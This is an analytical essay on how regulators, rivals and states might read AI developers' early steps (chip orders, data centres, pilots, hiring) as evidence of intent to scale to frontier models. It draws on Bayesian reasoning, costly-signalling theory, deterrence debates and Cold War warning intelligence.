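# What an AI Developer's Early Steps Reveal About Its Intent to Scale

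## What counts as an early step and what intent to scale means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and training one usually takes close to the most computing power used for any model to date. Developers, which may be companies, state bodies or other organisations, work up to such models in stages. They buy or rent specialised chips, hire researchers, build data centres, train smaller models and try out products. Regulators, competitors and foreign governments watch these early steps to work out which developers plan to continue to the frontier, because it may be too late to respond once a finished model appears. This is difficult because many organisations take the same steps and then stop.

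Suppose two organisations each order 4,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a unit for measuring AI computing power. One is an online retailer that wants better product recommendations, and the other is a start-up that plans to train a frontier model within three years. Both need a building with plenty of power and cooling, both advertise for engineers who can keep a large cluster running, and both may well train a modest language model in the first year. An observer who sees only the order should probably guess that it came from the retailer. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to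 recommender systems, smaller companies' language models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Frontier developers make up an even smaller share of buyers than of chips.

### What a frontier training run takes

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run sets those numbers. The computer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process. Heim and Koessler (2024) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* against confusing this total with a chip's speed. In their example, one Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, gets through about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations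 in a week. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One A100 would need about 2.6 million weeks to do that many.

Developers pay for this because more compute has so far reliably produced better models. More compute lets a developer use more parameters and more data, and researchers have found that a model's error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as training compute rises. They call these regularities scaling laws. Error and usefulness are different things, but Heim and Koessler point out that they tend to improve together. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation, so compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold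 in all.

The compute used to train frontier models grows quickly, so an observer has to judge a chip order against the frontier at the time it was placed. The 4,000 H100s each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would need four years at full speed to match Grok 4's training compute, and real clusters never reach full speed. Epoch AI has found economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of chips, and four years of fivefold annual growth would put the frontier 625 times higher. Yet the same 4,000 chips have a little over half the speed of the cluster that probably trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. An order that would have put a developer close to the frontier in 2022 is only a starting point in 2026.

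Chips are only part of what a developer must assemble. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs to AI as data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Of these, compute is the slowest to put in place at scale and the easiest for outsiders to see. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle, $32 billion of construction and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. Build times vary by site, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Developers also need skilled people in place before a large training run, because those people spend much of their time on smaller runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research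 and experiments, and a minority went to final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Because a data centre takes two years to build and the compute that frontier models need grows fivefold a year, a developer that wants its own site to open at the frontier must break ground when the best models need about one twenty-fifth of the compute it is building for. It has to commit itself, at least partly, long before it has anything to show. The wait can be shorter, since a developer can rent from somebody who broke ground earlier, and some sites go up faster. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Two years is therefore a typical warning time, but an observer can't count on it.

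### Want, could and will

The start-up and the retailer each raise three separate questions: whether the developer wants to train a frontier model, whether it could with the chips, power, people and money it has or can raise, and whether it will. Intent to scale concerns only the first. Observers often confuse these questions, usually by assuming that a developer with many chips plans to train a frontier model.

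Chip ownership alone is a poor guide to a developer's intent to scale. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. Judged by its chips alone, Meta looked at least as able as OpenAI to train a frontier model. But Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements on Instagram, and outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 it split them roughly evenly between that work and frontier AI. Late that year Meta changed course, offering top researchers enormous pay packages and promising its new frontier laboratory as much compute as anyone in the industry. Much of the hardware was already in place, but the company's plan for it had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a search through chip purchases alone would have missed two of the developers most determined to scale.

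Outside estimates of compute are very uncertain even for these heavily watched companies. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The range is wide mainly because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among its own frontier research, its cloud customers and other uses.

"Intent" also suggests something more settled than what many organisations have. The start-up may have bought its 4,000 chips to find out whether it is any good at training models, in which case there is no plan to discover yet. (Some states have similarly acquired the means to build nuclear weapons and left the decision open. Analysts call having those means latency.) Or people within the organisation may disagree. The head of research may want a frontier model while the finance director wants to recover the cost of the chips by leasing them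 out, and the board may have approved only the first year's budget. They could all describe the company's intentions honestly and still contradict one another.

Plans also change after construction begins. The data centre builder Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. xAI was expanding its second site at the same time, and by November Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data centre in the world, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The rental alone was therefore weak evidence that xAI was scaling back.

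Someone can therefore read intent correctly and still get the outcome wrong. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the start-up wants to reach the frontier, a 50% chance that it finds the money and staff if it does, and a two-in-three chance that it sticks to the plan once it has both. The chance of a frontier model is then 20%. The numbers are invented, but any forecast based on intent also has to account for whether the developer can get the resources and whether it will stick to the plan.

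### The early steps

An early step is a limited, observable action that could precede frontier training without requiring it to follow. The main kinds are these:

| Early step | Use to a developer bound for the frontier | Why another developer would take it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting chips, building data centres | Computing power for experiments and the main run | Cloud rental, recommender systems, running other developers' models |
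| Small training runs | Practice, and measurements that help predict how a larger model will perform | A small specialised model is all it wants |
| Hiring | People who have run large clusters and large experiments | Fitting existing models into its own products |
| Publications and public statements | Recruits, investors, standing among researchers | Academic credit, publicity |
| Pilot products | Users and revenue that justify the next run | The product is the whole business |
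| Legal declarations | Compliance, once a planned run falls under a reporting rule | Caution about an unclear rule |

Data and algorithms have no row of their own. They are easy to copy and leave little physical trace, so outsiders mostly learn about them through hiring and publications. Large data centres, by contrast, are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is visible in satellite photographs. But Epoch AI acknowledges in its account of data centres that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the compute inside. A photograph can therefore help establish whether somebody could train a large model, but it is much weaker evidence of who intends to.

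Public statements directly answer whether a developer intends to scale, and they are easy to make. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold observes that the major American laboratories all say they are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what people can) or at superintelligence, which would surpass people in nearly every domain. He adds that the leading Chinese laboratories speak instead of the national goal of AI leadership by 2030. Nobody needs to infer these companies' intent from their purchases. Early steps matter most for developers that have said nothing or that have reasons to misstate their plans.

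### Who needs the answer, and what mistakes cost

Regulators need to know which developers intend to scale so they can decide where to look. Some laws use training compute as a first filter, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few. A regulator that could tell early which small developers meant to grow could start talking to those and leave the others alone. If it wrongly suspects a university laboratory, the laboratory has to deal with paperwork and pay for legal advice, while if it overlooks a developer that is quietly scaling up, it may not learn of the model until training has ended.

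Companies study each other for commercial reasons. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. A company that overestimates a competitor's plans may sign chip contracts it can't pay for, and one that underestimates them may be too late to buy chips or hire the best engineers.

The stakes of overestimating a rival are higher between states. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. For example, the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in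 a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and so miscalculate. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that a government may attack because it believes a rival is close to a decisive weapon, whether or not the rival is.

Underestimates happen too, although the usual example, DeepSeek's R1 model, is less clear than it looks. When the Chinese company released R1 in January 2025, senior American policymakers professed surprise, and Arnold takes this as a sign that watching chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites later analysis that a naive extrapolation of scaling laws would have predicted R1's performance. If that is right, observers had the evidence but didn't draw the conclusion. Arnold's general point still holds, since algorithms matter and are hard to see,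 but R1 is weaker support for it than he suggests.

States that agreed to limit AI development would face the problem most directly, because each would want to know that the others had no hidden project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes well-known companies, which inspectors can visit, from secret state programmes, where the main difficulty may be learning that the project exists at all. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is fairly optimistic about detection. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work, and expects a determined intelligence service to notice any large effort. That is plausible, but an order for 4,000 chips isn't a large effort, and a party that waits for the project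 to become large loses most of its warning time.

Reassurance also matters in proposals that would keep development going. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies, partly because it could assure adversaries that there were no secret clusters or training runs.

### A policy that depends on early detection

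The best-known proposal that depends on interpreting a rival's AI project is Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, so each great power would sabotage a rival's bid for such control, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Because each side knows this, neither makes the bid. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

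MAIM works only if governments can see what they are supposed to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the forbidden activity must be clear, connected to the outcome that the deterring state fears, and open to monitoring. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, notes that MAIM also assumes observers can spot dangerous progress in time to interrupt it. Governments also have to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", in the words of *Superintelligence Strategy*, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

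The puzzle of the two chip orders also arises between states, where a misreading could lead to military conflict. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is racing ahead and begins sabotage, when the chips were for a national cloud computing programme. In his example of a miss, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. He doubts that either government would tell a threatening project from a harmless one accurately and in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether a state would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. This doubt applies most to the earliest steps, because they look the most harmless.

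In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and agreed warnings would improve visibility. This is fair, but their preferred red line is a fleet of AI systems that design their successors without human help. By the time a developer can cross that line, it has bought the chips, hired the staff and trained a very capable model, and its early steps are years old.

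They also propose a test of intent. If a rival keeps hardening its project against attack and refuses transparency even after warnings and limited sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a government whose data centres have just been attacked has good reason to protect them whatever it uses them for. Refusing inspectors is ambiguous as well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. A government with no plans to build superintelligence might well refuse such access.

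## When an action reveals intent: probability, cost and options

Early steps are ambiguous in the same way as a refusal to admit inspectors. How strongly a step indicates intent to scale depends on how many times more often developers that intend to scale take it than organisations that don't, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If both groups take the step equally often, the ratio is 1 and an observer learns nothing about intent from it, however dramatic it looks.

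### Bayes' rule and 200 organisations

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability from the eighteenth century, turns a likelihood ratio into a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the cases where something is true with the cases where it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer watches 200 organisations, of which 10 intend to scale. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Before any of them acts, the odds that a given organisation intends to scale are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19, which is a probability of 5%. This starting probability is the base rate.

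Now one of the organisations launches a pilot product, say a chatbot for a few thousand users. If 90% of the organisations that intend to scale launch such a pilot and 60% of the rest do too, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to 19 and the probability to about 7%. Another organisation buys a large dedicated cluster, meaning thousands of connected chips that it keeps for training. If 70% of the organisations that intend to scale do this and only 5% of the rest, the ratio is 14, the odds are 14 to 19, and the probability is about 42%. Counting heads gives the same answers:

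| What the observer sees | Of the 10 that intend to scale | Of the 190 that don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 190 | 1 | 5% |
| A pilot | 9 | 114 | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| A cluster | 7 | 9.5 | 14 | 42.4% |
| Both, if independent | 6.3 | 5.7 | 21 | 52.5% |
| No pilot | 1 | 76 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| No cluster | 3 | 180.5 | 0.32 | 1.6% |

Most of the cluster buyers are not serious developers, even though 70% of serious developers buy a cluster. Nine or ten of the buyers come from the 5% of the other 190 organisations that buy one, compared with seven from the serious group.

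The answer also depends on numbers that an observer can only guess. If 2 of the 200 organisations intend to scale instead of 10, buying a cluster raises the probability that an organisation intends to scale to only 12%. If the base rate stays at 5% but 10% of the other organisations buy clusters, the probability is 27%. Even an observer who is confident that clusters are strong evidence needs to know roughly how many serious developers there are. Such counts are scarce outside a few well-documented fields, such as nuclear weapons, where 31 states have had the means to make the necessary material.

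### Steps that share a cause, and steps that never come

The 52.5% for an organisation with both a pilot and a cluster depends on the two steps being independent within each group, and they may well not be. Suppose most of the nine or ten unserious cluster buyers bought their chips to improve a popular product. Then nearly all of them, say 95%, have also launched a pilot. Among cluster buyers, a pilot is then more common in the unserious group (95%) than in the serious one (90%), so seeing one lowers the probability that a cluster buyer is serious from 42% to 41%.

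The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose a start-up raises a large sum and, over the next few months, hires thirty engineers, leases chips and announces a research programme. If each of these last three steps is three times as common among developers that intend to scale, multiplying the ratios as if the steps were independent gives a ratio of 27 and a probability of 59%. But if the funding round has a ratio of 3, and any company with that much new money would have done all three things, the right ratio is 3 and the probability is 14%. An analyst with a long list of indicators can therefore become very confident from a single event. The analyst can avoid this by estimating how likely each new step is, given everything already known, among developers that intend to scale and among those that don't.

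Missing steps are evidence too. If an organisation never buys a cluster, the probability that it intends to scale falls from 5% to 1.6%. Launching a pilot is only weak evidence of intent to scale, but nearly every serious developer launches one, so never launching one is fairly strong evidence against it. It lowers the probability to 1.3%, slightly further than never buying a cluster does.

However, the absence of a step is weak evidence until the step is due. If only 10% of serious developers and 1% of the others would have bought a cluster within six months, an organisation without one at that point still has a 4.6% chance of being serious. Absence is also weaker evidence if the observer could have missed the cluster. Suppose half of all clusters escape attention, for example because developers rent them through a cloud company, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Finding a cluster is still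 as strong evidence as before, because the detection rate falls by the same proportion for both groups. But failing to find one, even when it is due, lowers the probability only to 3.4%.

### Why a step must cost pretenders more

The gap between 70% and 5% was an assumption, but economists offer a reason to expect a gap in real life. A step separates two groups when those who lack the hidden quality would lose more by taking it than they would gain by being mistaken for those who have it.

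The classic model concerns job applicants. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell productive workers, worth 2 to the firm, from less productive ones, worth 1. Education in the model teaches nothing useful but takes effort and money, and each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the productive workers study, and the employer can correctly infer productivity from education. The same happens for any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

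Expense alone doesn't achieve this. If a unit of education cost both kinds of worker the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from the diploma. Economists call an action a costly signal when its cost deters people who are pretending but not people who are sincere.

The same arithmetic applies to a start-up. Suppose that being taken for a future frontier developer is worth $50 million to it in cheaper funding. A press release costs nothing, so every start-up that wants the money issues one. But a start-up with no use for chips would lose $10 million by putting down a non-refundable $60 million deposit on them. One that was going to buy the chips anyway loses only the cost of paying early, perhaps $5 million, so only the serious start-up pays the deposit. If a funding boom raises the value of being believed to $100 million, a start-up with no use for the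 chips will pay too, and the same deposit is no longer evidence of intent to scale.

Signals can fail in other ways in Spence's model, and these apply rather well to AI developers. Employers can settle into demanding a modest credential that everyone obtains because anyone without it looks worse than average, so the credential persists without distinguishing between workers. Having trained a language model may be becoming such a credential among large technology companies. Spence also notes that if education raises productivity enough, everyone invests in it and it may cease to be a signal. A cluster that its owner can profitably rent out during a chip shortage has the same problem. A signal must also be available at a level that deters less productive workers but not more productive ones. If workers could buy only 1 or 3 units of education, 1 unit would not deter the less productive and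 3 would be too much for anyone. Similarly, a middling developer may find that a pretender could also afford everything it can.

Observers of AI developers can't correct their beliefs as easily as the employer in Spence's job market model. That employer hires repeatedly, sees how productive each recruit is, and corrects any mistaken belief about diplomas. Observers see only a few cases and often learn the outcome years later, when chip prices and the state of the frontier have changed. They could therefore be wrong for a long time about what a cluster means.

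### Signals and indices

Spence took part of his vocabulary from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) asked how states judge each other's intentions. Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises Jervis's distinction between signals and indices. Signals are statements or gestures that an actor can make "on the cheap". Indices are evidence of expected behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Spence used the words slightly differently. For him, a signal is anything the applicant can alter, at whatever cost, and an index is something the applicant can't alter, such as age. Later writers mostly speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

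An observer of AI developers would most like to find what Jervis calls indices. Heat from a data centre is one example, because nobody can run 100,000 chips without producing it. But the heat shows only that chips are running, and chips working on advertisements give off the same heat. Spence describes a borderline case. A loan applicant could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the cost so far exceeds the gain that nobody does, so home ownership is an index in practice. A gigawatt data centre is probably similar. It is hard to believe anyone would build one for show, so it is good evidence that its owner expects to use a great deal of compute for some purpose.

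*Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia article, describes the extreme case, in which each type of player has a signal that no other type can send. In frontier AI, the only such signal seems to be a finished frontier model, which comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Some costs fall immediately, and others only if the actor backs down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat credible. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down, usually from voters who dislike broken promises. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

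The political scientist Kai Quek pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) that these are two of four kinds of cost. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the sender does next. Quek added installment costs, which fall later whatever the sender does next, as when the United States commits itself to maintaining a nuclear base abroad. He also added reducible costs, which fall now but which the sender can offset by following through. His example is packing one's bags before threatening to move out, since the packing is wasted only if one stays.

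A developer's early steps include all four kinds of costly signal. Money it spends training a model that it then discards is a sunk cost. A founder who promises investors a frontier model by a certain date has tied hands, at least a little. A ten-year electricity contract that the company must pay whether or not it uses the power is an installment cost. Software for running very large clusters comes closest to a reducible cost, because the company pays for it early and recovers the cost only by training something very large.

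Quek tested how people respond to each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online that Country X was threatening war with Country Z over a piece of territory. Each participant learned that X's threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

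| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low cost worked no better than no cost. Quek thinks this fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can show that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a full one. A company that announces a frontier model and then orders 100 chips might make the same impression. Only reducible costs helped at both low and high levels. The benefit of high installment costs over a free threat was weak and could have been due to chance.

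These ratings measure what people believe about an imaginary country, so they can't show whether the beliefs would be correct. An earlier experiment by Quek, a game played for money, gives more direct evidence. Players whom the experimenter had made more resolved were more likely to sink costs, so sinking costs was a real sign of resolve. But the players who received this signal gave way equally often whether or not they saw it. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries, argues that personal biases and organisational habits influence which indicators observers find credible.

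The no-bluffing result does not hold in every real case, which Fearon himself calls a puzzle. The political scientist Slantchev gives one possible reason in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005). Military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time, because troops cost money and also make a war easier to win. In a model that allows for both effects, bluffing becomes possible, and a military move can also create a commitment that did not exist before.

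Chips probably work in a similar way. A company might buy a cluster mainly to impress investors, then decide a year later to scale because the cluster, already paid for, has made a frontier run much cheaper. An observer who inferred that intent from the purchase would have been wrong at the time.

The four kinds of cost can also support promises of restraint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied them to AI policy in 2023, with examples such as tools that account for how data centres use their chips and public commitments to test models. But it is harder to prove that one does not intend to scale. The online retailer with 4,000 chips has no obvious purchase it could make to show that it isn't interested in frontier models. It would have to give something up, perhaps by letting outsiders audit its computing, which would inconvenience an honest retailer nearly as much as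 a dishonest one.

### Signals meant for an audience, and preparations that leak

An observer should read a company's press release about a data centre differently from its application for a power connection to the same site. The company writes the press release to influence what people believe, but it files the application because it needs electricity, and observers learn from it only incidentally.

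A message meant for an audience is good evidence of intent if it costs more to send than a pretender would gain from being believed. A developer that doesn't expect anyone to see its preparations has no reason to fake them, so even a cheap step can be informative if it has little use except on the way to a frontier model. For example, software that coordinates 50,000 chips costs very little compared with the chips, but few organisations with other plans would place an internal order for it. However, developers read the same reports as everyone else. Once they learn that analysts search permit applications, some will file them through subsidiaries, and others may file for sites they don't plan to build.

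Developers have reasons to exaggerate their plans. Investors pay more for a company that might reach the frontier than for one that will sell a modest product, and talented researchers prefer to join the more ambitious company. Exaggeration may also scare off competitors. If a developer convinces the market that it will spend $50 billion, a smaller company's backers may decide that a $2 billion attempt is hopeless, and the developer gets this benefit whether or not it spends the money. Companies regularly announce more data centre capacity than they build, and all of these motives probably contribute.

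A commitment that ties a developer's hands discourages exaggeration only if someone punishes the developer for breaking it. If a developer borrows against a promised data centre and doesn't build it, the lenders can enforce their contract. But investors who were promised superintelligence within a few years may let a missed deadline pass, because they have forgotten the date or don't want to admit they believed it.

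A developer has equally good reasons to hide an intent to scale. If it reveals its plans, it may pay more for land and chips, lose staff to worried competitors, and attract regulators sooner than it would like. States can have a much stronger motive for secrecy. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) analyses bargaining in which a threat may damage the whole relationship between two countries as well as settle the dispute. Because of this risk, a state that cares little about the issue has reason not to make threats, so even a threat made only in words can convey information. But a resolved state is tempted to behave like an unresolved one so that its rival is unprepared. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, where each great power stands ready to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, a government making a serious bid would have every reason to claim its cluster was for something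 harmless, such as weather forecasting.

If start-ups mostly exaggerate their plans and secretive states mostly hide theirs, a bold announcement from a start-up should get a likelihood ratio near 1, and modest public statements from a state should not reassure anyone. An admission that hurts the speaker is stronger evidence. A start-up that tells its investors it has given up on frontier models is probably telling the truth, because it expects to lose money by saying so.

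### A pilot buys information

Cost also matters for developers that aren't trying to impress or mislead anyone. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) studies firms that face an expensive decision with an uncertain payoff. If the investment is hard to undo and the firm can wait, it is often worth paying a small amount to learn more before deciding. That payment buys an option, the right but not the obligation to go ahead later.

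Suppose a pilot, consisting of a small model and a trial product, costs $10 million and shows for certain whether spending a further $100 million will return $300 million or nothing. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the chance of success. If the pilot succeeds, the developer goes on to make $200 million, before subtracting the cost of the pilot. Otherwise it stops. Its average gain, in millions of dollars, is 200p − 10, which is positive when p is above 5%. A developer that skips the pilot and commits the $100 million untested gains 300p − 100 on average, which is positive only when p is above 33%.

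At p = 20%, for example, the pilot gains $30 million on average and the untested commitment loses $40 million. A sensible developer therefore runs the pilot and, four times out of five, walks away afterwards. So a pilot shows only that the developer puts the chance of success above 5%, and a great many organisations could honestly make that estimate. The commitment is much better evidence of intent, because only a far more confident developer would make it.

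The comparison is even more lopsided than that, because a developer that commits without a pilot could usually have run one first. Skipping the pilot makes financial sense only if p is above 90%, since below that the expected saving from avoiding a failed $100 million investment exceeds the pilot's $10 million fee. But if a year spent on the pilot would let competitors in and cut the return from $300 million to $200 million, skipping it makes sense whenever p is above 45%. A developer that goes straight to a large commitment is therefore either nearly certain of success or in a hurry.

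The option model also offers a possible explanation for why 60% of unserious organisations run pilots. Suppose that 114 of the 190 put their chance of success at 10%, and the other 76 put it at 2%. All 114 run a pilot, and none would commit without one. Each plans to scale only if the pilot works, which is a form of hedging, since it builds up the means while leaving the decision open. If their estimates are right, about 11 of the pilots succeed, and those organisations then have good reason to scale. An observer who had correctly identified the 10 organisations that meant to scale from the start, and stopped watching the others, would miss more than half of those with a reason to scale.

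The developer's actions after the pilot therefore reveal more about its intent than the pilot does. If it spends the further $100 million after seeing the result, it has decided to scale, but if it runs a second small pilot, it may still be looking for a reason to continue.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

This reasoning assumes that developers weigh costs against expected returns, but some don't. A founder may believe in a 50% chance of success when the evidence supports 5%, and spend accordingly. The spending still shows what the founder wants, even though overconfidence makes the venture more likely to fail. Imitation and politics are worse problems. If a board approves a cluster because its competitors have one, or a minister wants a national supercomputer to open in an election year, the purchase may show no plan to train anything in particular.

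Being able to resell the chips weakens the evidence. Suppose the developer in the option example can recover $60 million of its $100 million by selling or leasing the chips if the project fails. It then risks only $40 million, and committing without a test pays once p is above 17%, rather than 33%. If it can recover $90 million, the threshold falls to just under 5%, and the large commitment reveals no more than the $10 million pilot did.

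Chips are general-purpose, and xAI's decision to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that an owner can find another use for a very large cluster. The price of a purchase is therefore a poor measure of how strong it is as evidence of intent. A better measure is how much the buyer would lose by changing its mind. By that measure, $20 million of software and staff for one enormous training run may be stronger evidence than $100 million of chips when demand for chips is high. The same chip order becomes stronger evidence in a glut, because the chips lose resale value.

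The last difficulty is that developers differ in wealth. The 33% threshold doesn't depend on the developer's budget, since a bet with worse odds is a bad one for a rich company too. But a start-up that would go bankrupt if the project failed will want much better odds, while a rich company may accept worse ones. It may treat the $100 million as insurance against missing something important, or not look at the spending very closely. The 4,000 chips that might use up a start-up's entire funding are less than 0.2% of what Meta owned at the end of 2025, so an order of that size from Meta should hardly change anyone's opinion of its intent.

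Rich developers still face painful trade-offs, which tend to arise when they divide up the resources they already have. Meta can't use the chips it gives to its frontier laboratory to select advertisements, which are how it makes its money. Moving a large share of its existing chips from advertising to the laboratory would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than a much larger order for new chips, though it would be much harder for outsiders to see.

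## What intelligence warning has learned about reading preparations

States also take early steps before attacking a neighbour, such as calling up reservists, stockpiling ammunition and moving troops to the border. Sometimes they do all of this and then send everyone home. During the Cold War, American analysts who specialised in warning intelligence tried to tell which preparations were real. Cynthia Grabo worked for the government's main warning committee throughout its existence, from 1950 to 1975, and wrote a classified handbook on the method in the early 1970s. A shortened public edition, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002.

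### Writing the list first

Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing things the Soviet Union might do before it started a war. Grabo calls each item an indicator, meaning a step that analysts think an adversary should or may take to prepare to fight. Information that the step is under way is an indication. If the indicator is "the army takes trucks from civilians," an indication could be a traveller's report that farms near the border have lost their trucks at harvest time. The distinction keeps analysts from mistaking their expectations for knowledge.

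The items came from three sources. Logic and long precedent gave analysts the steps that no army can skip, such as supplying its troops and ordering them to attack. More specific items came from the adversary's military doctrine, because staff officers mostly do what they were trained to do. The third source was the same state's behavior in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in war, because if a crisis fades away, nobody can be sure which steps were real preparations.

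An observer of AI developers could compile a list in much the same way. Logically, a developer must get a great deal of computing power from somewhere. The nearest thing to doctrine is the common practice of testing ideas on small models before a large run. Recent conduct means the histories of developers that reached the frontier, though these histories are few and soon out of date. Grabo had the same worry about China, whose entry into the Korean War she thought invaluable to study but not a sure guide to what its leaders would do next time.

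She had modest hopes for the lists themselves. Even a major mobilisation may include only a small fraction of the steps on a thorough list, and intelligence services will detect fewer still. If, to use invented numbers, a list had 100 items, preparing for war involved 30 of them and observers detected 10, then 90 items would still be blank on the eve of war. She writes that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". In her experience the lists were most useful to the people who wrote them, because they had to work out in detail how an adversary would prepare.

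Very early steps were especially hard to use. Analysts at first sorted indicators as long-range, intermediate or short-range, but this misled them. A programme to build many submarines might come years before a war or have nothing to do with one. Steps that looked like last-minute preparations sometimes came months ahead, while in Hungary in 1956 the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days. Analysts eventually abandoned the sorting and removed some of the longest-term indicators.

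This suggests that an AI developer's first chip order may reveal little, since it is more like the submarine programme than like troops at a border. But Grabo was trying to warn of a particular attack, and she still valued large, costly shifts of resources from civilian to military use as long-term evidence of a government's priorities. Early steps are therefore more useful for judging whether a developer intends to scale than for predicting when.

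### Finding the decision behind the steps

Grabo thought the analyst's most useful tool was a good chronology, a list of every relevant event, report and rumour in the order things happened. Analysts tend to file information by when it arrives, but some of it arrives months late. Sorting it by when things happened can show that seemingly unrelated events began at the same time. For example, a change in a government's propaganda may coincide with its first secret call-up of reservists, which suggests that a single decision led to both.

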